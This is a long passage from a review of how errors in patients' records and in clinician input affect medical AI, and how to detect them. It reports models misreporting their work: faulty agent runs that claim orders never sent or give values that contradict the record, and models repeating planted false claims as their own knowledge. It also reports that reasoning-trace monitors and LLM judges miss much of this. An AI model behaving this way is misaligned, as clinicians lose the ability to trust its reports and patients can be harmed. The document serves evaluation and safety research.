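Clinicians can also pass their own mistaken ideas to the model. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) gave LLMs the reasoning of simulated clinicians, some of it sound and some deliberately wrong, and the models' recommendations shifted towards the reasoning they were given. A doctor who types in a belief and gets it back as advice may mistake the reply for an independent opinion. The study tested no human clinicians, so it doesn't show how often they would make this mistake.

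Searches of PubMed, preprint servers and the web found no trial that deliberately put errors into an AI's input and then measured what clinicians did with its advice. The closest is a Japanese trial in which 22 physicians read 16 cases based on histories that patients had entered into a questionnaire program (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*). The program also produced a list of ten possible diagnoses from those entries. One group of physicians saw the list and the other didn't, and both had two minutes for each case (*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, the trial's main report).

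The physicians and the program therefore depended on the same patient reports, and in 8 of the 16 cases the list lacked the right diagnosis. But the researchers did not put false information in any history or compare false and true versions. A list could miss the right diagnosis even when the history was accurate, because the disease was unusual. The physicians also had only two minutes and a booklet, with nobody to question.

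A written case can't settle the question, because readers can't find out what it leaves out. The simulated clinic in Madrid would be a better test, since its doctors could ask their patients anything. Researchers could write two versions of each simulated patient, one who remembers his apixaban and one who forgets it unless the doctor asks about blood clots, and let half of the doctors use the assistant. The trial would need the doctors without AI for comparison, because they will often miss the drug too.

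Scoring would also have to change, because a trial that graded only the final decision would either credit doctors for a wrong decision or penalize them for not knowing something they hadn't been told. A better outcome measure, as in tests of models, would be whether the doctor asked the question that would reveal the clot or made the advice conditional.

It isn't obvious which group would do better. A fluent recommendation to send the man home might end the conversation before anybody asks whether he has ever had a blood clot. But the Madrid assistant suggested questions during the consultation, and a program can suggest a question like that every time, even when a tired doctor might forget it.

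## Tests of methods for detecting a wrong input

Clinicians often follow wrong advice, so hospitals may want software that detects the underlying error before anyone acts on it. All such software compares a statement with medical knowledge, the rest of the note, the hospital's own data or another source, and it can find an error only where the two disagree. Web search and warning prompts made models less likely to accept false medical claims, but they have the same limit.

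### Reading a model's reasoning and its answer

Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before their visible answer. If a false statement has misled a model, the trace or the answer might show it. Linzmayer and Elhadad tested this on 8,627 exam-style questions from MedMisBench. They ran each question with no added sentence, with the benchmark's false clinical claim supporting a wrong option, and with a bare assertion that the same wrong option was correct ("The correct answer is D"). Two more versions added a true claim or a true assertion.

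Two of the three models, the small R1-14B and the much larger gpt-oss-120b, show their full reasoning traces, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 shows only its answer. The table gives the share of answers that matched the planted wrong option.

| Model | No added sentence | False clinical claim | Bare assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 12.0% | 62.8% | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.1% | 42.6% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.2% | 21.5% | 48.6% |

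The assertion included no medical reason, yet it misled every model more than the invented claim did. The exam format may partly explain this, because a line that labels an answer as correct looks like an answer key. Charts also contain unsupported assertions, such as a diagnosis on a problem list with no supporting findings, but the experiment didn't test those.

When R1-14B answered the same questions again with nothing added, 20.5% of its correct answers became wrong. Attack success rates therefore include some changes that the added sentence did not cause. But only 5.2% of the repeated answers matched the planted option, compared with 69.4% after a false claim and 86.0% after a false assertion.

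The effect of a false assertion depended heavily on its source. For GPT-5.4, one raised the share of matching answers by 71 points when it came from an authority, 53 points when it had no source, and 4 points when it came from the patient.

Adding true sentences raised every model's accuracy above 88%, but Linzmayer and Elhadad report that result only for all sources pooled, so it doesn't settle whether models also discount accurate claims from patients. About a third of the questions named a patient as the source. GPT-5.4 answered 78.1% correctly with nothing added, so it could have ignored every true statement from a patient and still reached 88% by getting about 93% of the other questions right. R1-14B started at 47.4%, too low to reach 88% that way, so patients' true statements probably helped it. In any case, these patients give opinions about exam answers, not reports of which tablets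 they take.

Linzmayer and Elhadad then had another model, GPT-4.1, label whether each trace and each answer mentioned the false sentence, using 1,153 questions that gave no source for it. The traces mentioned it 81% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and the type of sentence. The answers mentioned it 46% to 90% of the time when it was a false clinical claim, but only 7% to 27% of the time when it was a bare assertion.

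These figures still overstate how often the model disclosed where the false claim came from, because repeating the claim counted as a mention even when the model presented it as its own knowledge. A doctor could read the claim in the answer without learning that it came from one line of the input.

An answer that doesn't mention the false sentence may still be unsafe. Among such answers, 61% to 88% had adopted the wrong option after a bare assertion, compared with 2% to 15% after a false clinical claim. A clinician doesn't know which kind of error the input contains, if any, and so can't tell which of these rates applies.

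### When the false sentence takes effect

A trace can lead to the planted answer without ever mentioning the sentence that caused it. To find where in the reasoning the influence builds up, Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such traces from R1-14B, 20 for each type of sentence, and did the following with each:

1. They cut the trace at regular points, every four sentences.
2. They pasted the part before the cut under the same question, with the false sentence removed.
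3. They let the model continue from there 30 times and counted how often it ended on the planted option.

Because the false sentence is gone, any bias towards the planted option must come from the reasoning already in the trace. If the model usually recovers when it continues from a short piece of the trace but not from a longer one, the influence entered between the two cuts.

With a false clinical claim, the continuations reached the planted option half the time once the model had a median of 35% of the trace. With a bare assertion, the median was 72%. The claim apparently becomes a premise early, and the later steps follow from it. The assertion seems to leave most of the reasoning unchanged and take effect near the conclusion.

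Linzmayer and Elhadad had no ordinary traces for comparison, so part of the late rise may only reflect models' tendency to commit to an answer late. The experiment also used only one small model. If the pattern holds more widely, a reviewer would need to look for different things depending on the type of error. A trace corrupted by a bare assertion should contain a conclusion that its own reasoning doesn't support, whereas one built on a false claim may be logically sound throughout.

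### A second model as monitor

Linzmayer and Elhadad also used a weaker model, GPT-4.1 mini, as a monitor. It read the case and either the trace or the answer, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had influenced the decision. They set the threshold so that 5% of runs with no added sentence triggered an alarm. The table shows the share of misled decisions that the monitor caught, first with general instructions and then with a description of what corrupted reasoning tends to look like.

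| Text the monitor read | General instructions | With the description |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, trace | 46% | 78% |
| gpt-oss-120b, answer | 9% | 23% |
| R1-14B, trace | 18% | 41% |
| R1-14B, answer | 18% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4, answer | 11% | 19% |

The best result came from the trace of a capable open model. The companies that make the leading commercial models withhold the full trace, so a hospital using one would have to rely on a method like the one in the bottom row. Linzmayer and Elhadad wrote the description of corrupted reasoning after studying the same data, so the results in the right-hand column probably overstate how well the description works.

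A 5% false alarm rate is also high when errors are rare. Suppose a false statement misleads the model in 1 of every 100 decisions. In 10,000 decisions, the best monitor would catch 78 of the 100 misled ones and raise 495 false alarms, so about one alarm in seven would be real. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, it caught 65% of misled decisions, and about two alarms in five would be real.

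The monitor read the case without the false sentence, so any reasoning that relied on that sentence looked unsupported. Linzmayer and Elhadad therefore consider their detection rates for false clinical claims closer to an upper bound. When a hospital chart contains a wrong entry, nobody has a clean copy to give the monitor, so advice that follows from the entry would look supported and get a low score.

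### Proofreading notes

Another approach is to have a model proofread the record itself. For *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) assembled 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one error. The error is a wrong diagnosis, next step, treatment, drug or causal organism. In one text, a young man collapses while pitching in a baseball game. The note gives a narrowed heart valve as the cause, but the examination findings fit a thickened heart muscle.

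Most of the texts are exam questions with a right or wrong answer written into the patient case. The other 488 are real notes from University of Washington hospitals, and medical students inserted an error in half of them. Models and doctors had to decide whether each text contained an error and, if so, find the sentence containing it.

Several groups have since tried to improve on the original scores. *MedGuards* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two AI agents to read each text separately and a third when the first two disagreed. This raised the accuracy of the underlying model, Doubao-1.5-thinking-pro, from 69.6% to 77.0%.

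| Reader | Correct on whether there was an error | Found the right sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 79.6% | 65.9% |
| Doctor 2 | 71.6% | 66.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 70.2% | 65.6% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 67.5% | 61.4% |
| MedGuards (2026) | 77.0% | 71.6% |

The doctors read only 569 of the 925 test texts, so the comparison is approximate. About half of the texts contain an error, so guessing would score about 50% in the first column.

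o1-preview flagged about 95% of the texts that contained errors, far more than either doctor, but its overall accuracy was lower, so it must also have flagged about 62% of the correct texts. That many false alarms would make it unusable on a real archive, where most notes have no such error. *MExAS* (2026) builds a more realistic collection from MEDEC and similar material, with errors in 189 of its 4,676 texts. At o1-preview's rates, a reviewer would get about 180 true alarms and 2,770 false ones.

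Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, designed a test that a model can't pass by over-flagging. They used pairs of notes that differ in one sentence, which is wrong in one note and right in the other. A model classified each note separately and got credit only if it flagged the wrong version and cleared the right one. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of the pairs.

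Of 15 publicly downloadable models, 13 averaged below 25% across four test sets in English, Chinese and Japanese, and the best averaged 28.0%. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, a commercial model from 2025, scored 42.3% on MEDEC's exam texts, compared with 24.3% for the best downloadable model. Newer and larger commercial models may score higher.

When a model flagged both the correct and the flawed note in a pair from MEDEC's exam texts, the evidence it cited for the flawed note included the altered sentence about 69% of the time, compared with about 13% for a sentence picked at random. Zhang and Beheshti also found that F1, a common score that combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are true, tended to reward flagging both notes. A model that flags every note gets an F1 of about 0.67 on a test where half the notes contain errors, even though it cannot distinguish the correct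 note from the flawed one in any pair.

For input errors, how researchers created them matters more than the scores. In MEDEC's exam texts, the patient's findings are true and the conclusion drawn from them is false, so medical knowledge is enough to catch the error. In the real notes, every planted error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note. This gave the readers a fair test but ruled out errors that no internal check can find, such as a blood thinner that nobody recorded. Zhang and Beheshti could not test omissions because the public sets of paired notes contain only substitutions. *MedErrBench* (2026) points out that most research on detecting errors in notes depends on MEDEC.

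### Comparing notes with the hospital's own data

Hospital records also contain tables of laboratory results, vital signs, prescriptions and procedures. *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced EHR-ReasonCon, a benchmark for checking notes against these tables. Unlike MEDEC, it uses discrepancies that occurred naturally. Eight annotators, who consulted physicians on difficult cases, examined 105 notes from an older version of MIMIC. They labelled 8,042 items, such as a drug, a symptom or a blood count, as consistent or inconsistent with the tables.

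Many of these items require more than simple matching. If a note describes a patient's condition in words, the annotator has to decide whether the measurements justify the description. If it describes a change over several days, the annotator has to look at the trend.

The annotators found that 2,195 items (27%) were inconsistent. The share was 42% in discharge summaries and about 16% in physicians' and nurses' notes. These are not error rates, because an item counted as inconsistent whenever the tables didn't support it, and a nurse may correctly write down something that nobody entered in a table.

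Kwon and colleagues also built a checker, EHR-Inspector, which works in four steps:

1. An LLM splits the note into passages and converts expressions such as "postoperative day 3" into dates.
2. It picks out the items that ought to have a counterpart in the tables.
3. It discards items that belong to the patient's past or to future plans.
4. It searches the tables with a set of query tools and labels each remaining item.

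With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the LLM, the checker identified and correctly labelled 73% to 80% of the annotators' items, depending on the type of note. About 72% of the items it reported were correct. An earlier checker with the same LLM correctly labelled only 28% to 49%. Any clinically reasonable match counted as correct in these scores. Under strict scoring, the new checker's figures fell to 63% to 73%. The most common mistake was deciding before collecting enough evidence.

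The scores combine confirming correct statements with catching discrepancies, two abilities of very different value. A program that picked out every item and called them all consistent would score about 73% overall, and about 84% on physicians' notes, without finding any discrepancies. EHR-Inspector had to find the items itself, so its labels are better than this comparison suggests, but its scores don't show what share of the discrepancies it caught.

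A tool like this suits errors like those Grattan and colleagues found by hand in copied intensive care notes, but it is much less suited to errors about what happened before admission. The tables mostly cover the current stay, so the third step removes the patient's history to avoid false alarms. When Kwon and colleagues left that step out, the share of reported items that were right fell from 72% to 63%. The tool would therefore usually not check a blood thinner that another hospital prescribed three months ago.

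### Checking what an AI agent does

AI agents can also act on the record, for example by ordering a drug after looking up a laboratory result. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested whether other models can catch an agent's mistakes, using a simulated hospital record with 100 de-identified patients. Ghafouri collected 193 correct runs, some by real agents and some scripted, and made 416 faulty copies with one error each. Six LLMs judged every run separately.

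How well the judges detected errors depended most on what they could see. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. Some errors cannot be detected from the final answer alone. For example, an agent that orders potassium without first checking the patient's level may give exactly the same final answer as one that checked.

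When the judges saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the record's responses, they flagged faulty runs 75 percentage points more often than the matching correct runs. Adding the reasoning to the actions and responses did not help overall, and it lowered detection of misreported values by 18 points.

A rule-based checker applied different tests to the same runs, such as whether the agent opened the right patient's record, looked up the required result before ordering, and calculated the dose correctly. The table shows the share of faults that the checker caught and the share that most of the judges flagged.

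| Fault | Faulty runs | Rule-based checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Order that ignores a laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Reported value that contradicts the record | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Claim to have placed an order that was never sent | 60 | 100% | 90% |
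| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All faults | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the checker and the judges caught 97% of the faults, because each caught some that the other missed. Adding more judges helped much less, because the judges tended to miss the same faults.

Misreported values were the remaining weak point. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts that had called a faulty run safe. In nine, the judge had detected that the reported value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway. MedGemma, the only judge with medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other judges missed none.

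The test behind the 97% can't show how often the checker would raise a false alarm on a sound run, because every correct run in it had already passed the checker. Ghafouri also calculates that if 1% of runs contained a fault, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be real.

The larger limitation for input errors is that both the checker and the judges treat the record as true. Suppose a laboratory mixes up two blood samples, so that a patient with dangerously high potassium has a low result on file. An agent that opens the right chart, reads the low result and orders the correct potassium dose for that result would pass every test in the table, even though the order could stop the patient's heart. An agent that questioned the result and placed no order might fail, because its action would not match the laboratory value.

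LLM judges have a related weakness when they check AI-written notes. Ghafouri cites a study by Fox and colleagues in which the judges detected added or altered content but were near chance at noticing what was missing.

### Checking with a new source

The invented figures used earlier for the emergency department show how much the choice of source matters. Of 1,000 patients with a head injury, 100 take a blood thinner and 30 of those don't mention it. If the drug is also missing from the chart, a proofreader, a monitor and a table checker can't detect the omission in any of the 30 records. Asking directly about blood thinners would find 25 of the 30 if it identified 95 of the 100 patients who take them. Pharmacy data covering half of the prescriptions would find 15. Using both would miss two or three, provided that the gaps in the pharmacy data are unrelated to the patients' memory.

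Much of the work on making medical AI reliable gives the model information other than facts about the patient. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviewed 44 studies. The most common method was retrieval, which gives the model relevant documents to work from. It cut hallucinations by 30% to 50%. Retrieving guidelines doesn't help with errors in patient facts. Retrieving the patient's chart can fill in what a doctor's typed summary leaves out, but not what is missing from the chart itself.

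Programs that reconcile medicines and allergies automatically have existed for years. Kwon and colleagues cite one from 2015 that looked for medication discrepancies in children's records, and one from 2022 that compared allergy lists with clinical notes after a drug provocation test. Both kinds of program compare two parts of the record, which is useful when one part has newer or better information, as when the notes record a provocation test but the allergy list still shows the old label.

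Software could also do some of the slow work of medication reconciliation by requesting the dispensing records, comparing the lists and flagging the differences. The patient or the pharmacy would still have to report any missing drug, and a person would have to ask the doctor which changes were intentional.

The table compares the methods on input errors.

| Method | What it compares the input with | Can catch | Cannot catch |
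|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a model's reasoning | The case, as the monitor receives it | Advice that relies on a claim outside the case | A false entry in the case itself |
| Proofreading a note | Medical knowledge and the rest of the note | A diagnosis that doesn't fit the findings, an impossible number | A forgotten drug, a plausible wrong number |
| Comparing notes with tables | The hospital's data on the current stay | A miscopied result, a drug that has since stopped | Most of the history, a mistake that is in both places |
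| Checking an agent's actions | The record and fixed rules | The wrong patient, a wrong dose, a skipped check | A correct action based on a false record |
| Asking the patient, calling the pharmacy or doing a test | Something outside the record | A forgotten drug, an outdated list, a false allergy label | Whatever the new source also doesn't know |

An intake chatbot could ask every patient the direct question before the visit, at almost no cost, and have them confirm the two or three facts that the likely advice depends on. It would still need to record the answers in a form that other tools use properly. If a model discounted patients' reports about their own medicines as heavily as GPT-5.4 discounted patients' false assertions, it might give too little weight to a line such as "patient confirms he takes apixaban".

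Labels showing where each fact came from could help the clinician, though they would have to give more than a name. The traffic light that helped doctors in Lahore rated the advice, whereas a label on the medication list could read "from the patient's answer to an open question today; pharmacy not contacted". The doctor would not learn of the missing apixaban from this label, but would know that the two-drug list came only from the patient's memory and that calling the pharmacy could still add something.

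## Observation of systems in use

Long before LLMs existed, clinics were using software that made clinicians ask more complete questions. Old and new studies of such tools in real clinics show that software can reduce omissions as well as pass them on. They also show that it is hard to tell from the record alone whether a more complete history is more accurate.

### The abdominal pain program

Sudden severe abdominal pain may mean appendicitis, which usually needs an operation, or something that will pass by itself. In the early 1970s a group in Leeds used a computer program to help tell them apart. It applied Bayes' rule to each patient's symptoms, using counts from past patients. In a controlled trial of 552 patients that ended in August 1972, the computer's diagnosis was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the most senior clinician who saw each patient.

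The clinicians also improved while the trial ran. The share of appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%, and surgeons did fewer abdominal operations that found nothing wrong. After the trial closed, both measures moved back towards their earlier levels. The computer's answers may have influenced the doctors. Another possible explanation is that the program needed the same findings for every patient, so somebody had to ask every question.

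Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tested the approach in eight centres with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. They compared a period with the computer to an earlier period without it. The mix of cases was similar in both, but this design cannot separate the computer's effect from the effects of other things that changed when it arrived, including how doctors took a history.

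In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Sutton (1989) reviewed diagnostic computer systems, which few hospitals used by then. Sutton judged them less accurate than clinicians and criticised the studies for poor design, bias and selective reporting. Yet patients did better where hospitals introduced the systems. Sutton attributed much of this improvement to structured data collection and some to the feedback doctors received on their results, and advised researchers to work on data collection and feedback instead.

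A 1987 comparison supports this view. Junior doctors correctly diagnosed 51% of 70 patients without a structured history sheet and 69% of 65 patients with one. With samples this small, the true gain could be anywhere from about 2 to 34 points. De Dombal, Dallos and McAdam later compared structured forms, live computer advice and computer-based teaching as separate aids for inexperienced doctors, in a series of 12,506 patients. The forms were first used to collect data for the program, but its developers were now testing whether the forms themselves improved diagnosis.

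A form like this helps prevent omissions, because an empty box shows that nobody has asked the question, but it does much less to prevent false answers.

### A safety net in Nairobi

The modern counterpart is a program that reads the note while the clinician writes it and points out what is missing. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses one called AI Consult. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Whenever a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the history or the diagnosis, GPT-4o reads everything entered so far and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician can ignore a yellow signal but must acknowledge a red one before continuing.

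*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes how Penda decided which gaps deserved a red alert. Missing vital signs did, because clinicians can hardly choose tests without them. Gaps in the history were harder to judge. The tool's early prompts for more history were reasonable, but they interrupted clinicians so often that Penda loosened the threshold, and later stopped the tool from prompting for history that its clinics don't routinely collect. A tool that flagged every relevant missing fact would catch more omissions, but only as long as clinicians kept reading its alerts.

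Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to the tool between January and April 2025. The reported total is 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the written records of a random sample of 5,666 visits.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits with the tool per error avoided |
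|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
| Tests | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the share of visits with a history-taking error fell from about 28% to about 19%. That was the largest relative improvement, and it came at the stage where input errors begin. The tool couldn't supply what a patient had left unsaid, but it could detect that something important was missing from the note, usually while the patient was still in the building. Some clinicians were used to writing their notes after the patient had gone to the pharmacy, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

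The raters counted a history-taking error when the written history was too thin or didn't fit the complaint. They would mark down a clinician who asked about allergies but didn't record the answer, and would miss a wrong answer that was recorded. Some of the 32% may therefore reflect better recording of questions that clinicians already asked. Better records would still help the next tool that reads the note, but they wouldn't change what the clinician knew.

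Penda tracked how often each clinician left a red alert unresolved, told clinicians how they ranked against colleagues, and coached them on the results. Over the study, the share of visits whose first signal was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to practise better, and they may be right. But a clinician under pressure to clear an alert can also type "no known allergies" without asking the patient, and a rater who sees only the note would count that as an improvement. The study did not test for this, but comparing a sample of notes with recordings of the visits would show whether it happened.

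OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physician raters. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that was not statistically significant.

A randomized trial in the same network followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled patients at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025 and assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94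 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the note comprehensive (odds ratio 1.68) and the recorded diagnosis appropriate (1.74) when the clinician had the tool. This is the second time the notes have improved, but no improvement in patients' health has been shown. Agweyu and colleagues could easily have missed a modest benefit, because most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does and there were fewer treatment failures than they had planned for.

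Clinicians in this trial did not defer much to the system. The experts judged about 92% of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%, and the experts thought most of the clinicians' responses were not justified. Automation bias, which shows up readily in trials with planted errors, was evidently not the main problem here.

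### Notes compared with the patients themselves

Both Penda studies judged diagnoses mostly from what clinicians had written. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) instead had a second clinician examine the same patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker saw each patient first and drafted a plan, then could revise it after an LLM commented on it. A physician then saw the patient independently, and the researchers had told patients to repeat everything they had said the first time. The physician treated the patient and later rated the two versions of the plan without being told which was which. The study covered 660 visits, but the ratings come from the later part of it, after the researchers fixed an error in the order in which physicians saw the plans.

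The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients after reading the tool's comments, and in 95% of visits they said it had helped them provide better care. But the physicians who had met the patients found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and the revisions lowered that by 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. About 43% of the plans missed a diagnosis both before and after revision.

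Academic doctors also rated the plans for 59 patients from the written notes. These patients were selected because the physician had rated the original plan as very harmful or had seen a large change between versions. The academic doctors judged that the LLM had cut the share of plans with an error by 15.8 percentage points. The physicians who had examined these patients put the reduction at 3.6 points, which was not statistically significant.

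Better documentation may have misled the reviewers, who never met the patients, but this may be only part of the explanation. Abaluck and colleagues offer others. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and the academic doctors, who had more training, may have valued long-term treatment more highly. The physicians on site may also have doubted that their patients would follow it. Whatever the reason, the result is grounds for discounting the Penda figures somewhat, although the tool, the country and the clinicians were different.

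Abaluck and colleagues also tested directly whether a poor history was making the LLM's advice worse. They kept the health worker's plan, replaced the health worker's account of symptoms and examination findings with the physician's, and ran the LLM again. If bad input were the main problem, the LLM's advice should have moved much closer to the physician's own plan.

Giving the model the physician's history changed its advice a little, mostly on laboratory tests. Test suggestions that brought the plan closer to the physician's rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that took it further away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Advice on drugs hardly changed. Even with the physician's history, the model made more than one suggestion per patient that took the plan further from the physician's.

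This is the closest that field research has come to an experiment on input quality, and it suggests that a better history helps but most of the disagreement remains. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, however, so some of the suggestions that departed from it may have been right. The researchers offered blood and urine tests for three common conditions to patients with relevant symptoms, and about 11% of the patients eligible for the anaemia test had an abnormal result. The physicians had ordered a test for fewer than one in ten of those patients, no better than the health workers.

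In the same tests, a health worker's edits made a good suggestion worse before it entered the record. The LLM had advised making sure that a patient's malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The health worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug. The patient turned out to be one of the few who had malaria, so the treatment was right by luck, but the final plan alone showed a malaria drug with no test to justify it.

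### A chatbot that takes the history

Some tools question patients directly. PreA, the intake chatbot discussed earlier as evidence on whether doctors copy AI content, was tested in a trial at two hospitals in western China from February to April 2025. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports results for 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. The chatbot ran on a phone and took voice or text. One group of patients used it alone, a second used it with a staff member's help, and a third did not use it.

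The conversation with PreA lasted about three and a half minutes and nine exchanges. PreA asked about the patient's problem and history, then produced one to three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each. The specialist received a report with the main complaint, symptoms, medical and family history, suggested tests, possible diagnoses and treatment recommendations. Specialists in the comparison group received a report with only the patient's age and sex.

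Specialists spent about 15 seconds reading PreA's report. Their consultations averaged 3.14 minutes, compared with 4.41 minutes without the chatbot. Patients found communication easier, and specialists rated the reports much more useful than the bare ones. The trial did not measure whether diagnoses were more often right, or whether the time saved came from doctors asking fewer questions. If it did, doctors lost a second chance to catch information missing from the report.

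PreA built its reports from people's answers, and in about a fifth of cases a relative or other carer answered. A carer may know the patient's medicines better than the patient does, or much less well. Consumer chatbots that connect to health records have more information to draw on, though OpenAI's also leaves the checking to the user.

The researchers had specialists view the report on the patient's own phone so that nobody could paste its text into the clinical notes. They tested for copying with a program trained to tell the notes of 576 patients who had used PreA from those of 300 who had not, and found no sign of copying. The two groups' notes also contained similar numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments.

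A program like this looks for patterns across hundreds of notes, so it would miss one false allergy carried over into a handful of them. The phone also contributed to the result, because the trial used it as a deliberate obstacle between the report and the EHR. A hospital that sent the report straight into the EHR would remove that obstacle.

The researchers who ran the PreA trial suggest using its reports as documentation aids. When reviewers compared PreA's histories with the specialists' notes, the two agreed in 65.8% of cases and seldom disagreed, but in roughly three cases out of ten the specialist had written no history. The reviewers rated PreA's histories 4.73 out of 5 on average and the specialists' 2.93, with the blank notes included in the specialists' average. Using the reports this way would leave far fewer gaps in the record, but many of its histories would rest on what one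 person told a chatbot in a waiting room.

### Medication reviews on NHS records

A tool that reads an existing record cannot question the patient, and it matters whether it treats the record as a description of the patient or as a list of what somebody once entered. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested this on the records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside, in north-west England. They gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b each patient's coded diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital episodes in date order, without doctors' free-text notes. They asked it to identify medication problems and propose what to do about them. An experienced clinician graded its work on 277 patients.

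The clinician found a problem that needed action in 206 patients, and the model flagged all of them. It also flagged 12 of the 71 patients who had none. But it correctly identified all the problems and the remedy in only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). Scores were lower for more complicated patients, averaging 0.83 out of 1 for those on up to four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more.

Normand and colleagues sorted 178 failures by cause. Only 25 were errors of medical fact, such as a belief that a heart drug contained an opioid. The others came from applying knowledge badly to the patient in question. In 42 patients, the model acted when it should first have gathered information, sometimes because it took an old entry as current. Several cases turned on what the record left out or no longer described:

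- A 39-year-old woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin on her GP record. The model recommended starting insulin urgently. She must already have been taking it, since nobody with that disease survives long without it, and the hospital probably supplied it for a pump.
- A 32-year-old woman on the contraceptive pill had a pregnancy on record from five months earlier. The model advised stopping the pill immediately, without first finding out whether she was still pregnant.
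- A 95-year-old man appeared to be taking two blood pressure drugs of the same type. An annotation explained that one was a substitute while the other was out of stock.
- An 84-year-old woman had a prescription for a statin, with a note telling her to stop it during a course of antibiotics. The model treated her as still taking it.

In the last two cases the record contained the correction and the model missed it. In the insulin case the record didn't mention insulin, but the clinician inferred that the entry was missing because the patient's diagnosis made it almost certain that she took it. The model treated the missing entry as evidence that her disease was untreated.

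The test's design was partly responsible for the errors. The instructions told the model to consider whether a problem was current and that two strengths of one tablet are often intentional, though it still went wrong on the second point. But they also required a specific action and ruled out vague advice, and the model had to answer in one pass without asking questions, even though a question was the right response for the woman with diabetes. Normand and colleagues think this design may have encouraged overconfidence, and they recommend letting such systems request more information.

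The grading has weaknesses too. The clinician worked alone and could see the model's answers while judging them, which encourages agreement. When the researchers ran the model again on the same patients, it flagged more than a third of those it had first left unflagged, yet the clinician had agreed with every original decision not to flag a patient. The clinician also saw the same record as the model, so neither would have noticed a missing medicine if nothing else in the record pointed to it. The researchers excluded 23 of their original 300 patients because of poor or insufficient data, so the study left out some of the worst records.

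The record's own codes could not replace the clinician. GPs code whether a medication review found a problem, but medicines changed within three months after 30.8% of the reviews coded as finding one and 30.2% of those coded as finding none. The similar rates suggest that these codes are a weak guide to what a review found.

An experienced clinician judged that if someone had followed the advice without checking it, 48.3% of the failures would have caused no harm, 43.5% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure, an instruction to stop a heart drug immediately, could have caused severe harm. Routine medication reviews leave time to reconsider advice, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to emergency departments.

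### Why harm from a wrong input is hard to recognise

Penda reviewed adverse events throughout its first study and found no case in which advice from AI Consult had directly caused harm. In the later trial, 27 patients were hospitalized and six died, and independent reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. These findings are good evidence that AI Consult was not giving reckless advice, but weaker evidence about input errors, because reviewers who rely on the same record can easily miss them.

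Suppose the man with the head injury goes home, bleeds overnight and ends up at a different hospital. The harm could be traced to the missing apixaban only if that hospital learned that he takes it and told the first one. Someone at the first hospital would then have to find out that the doctor had consulted an AI assistant, and recover the summary it received. Even then, staff would most naturally record the incident as "incomplete medication history", which is accurate but doesn't mention AI.

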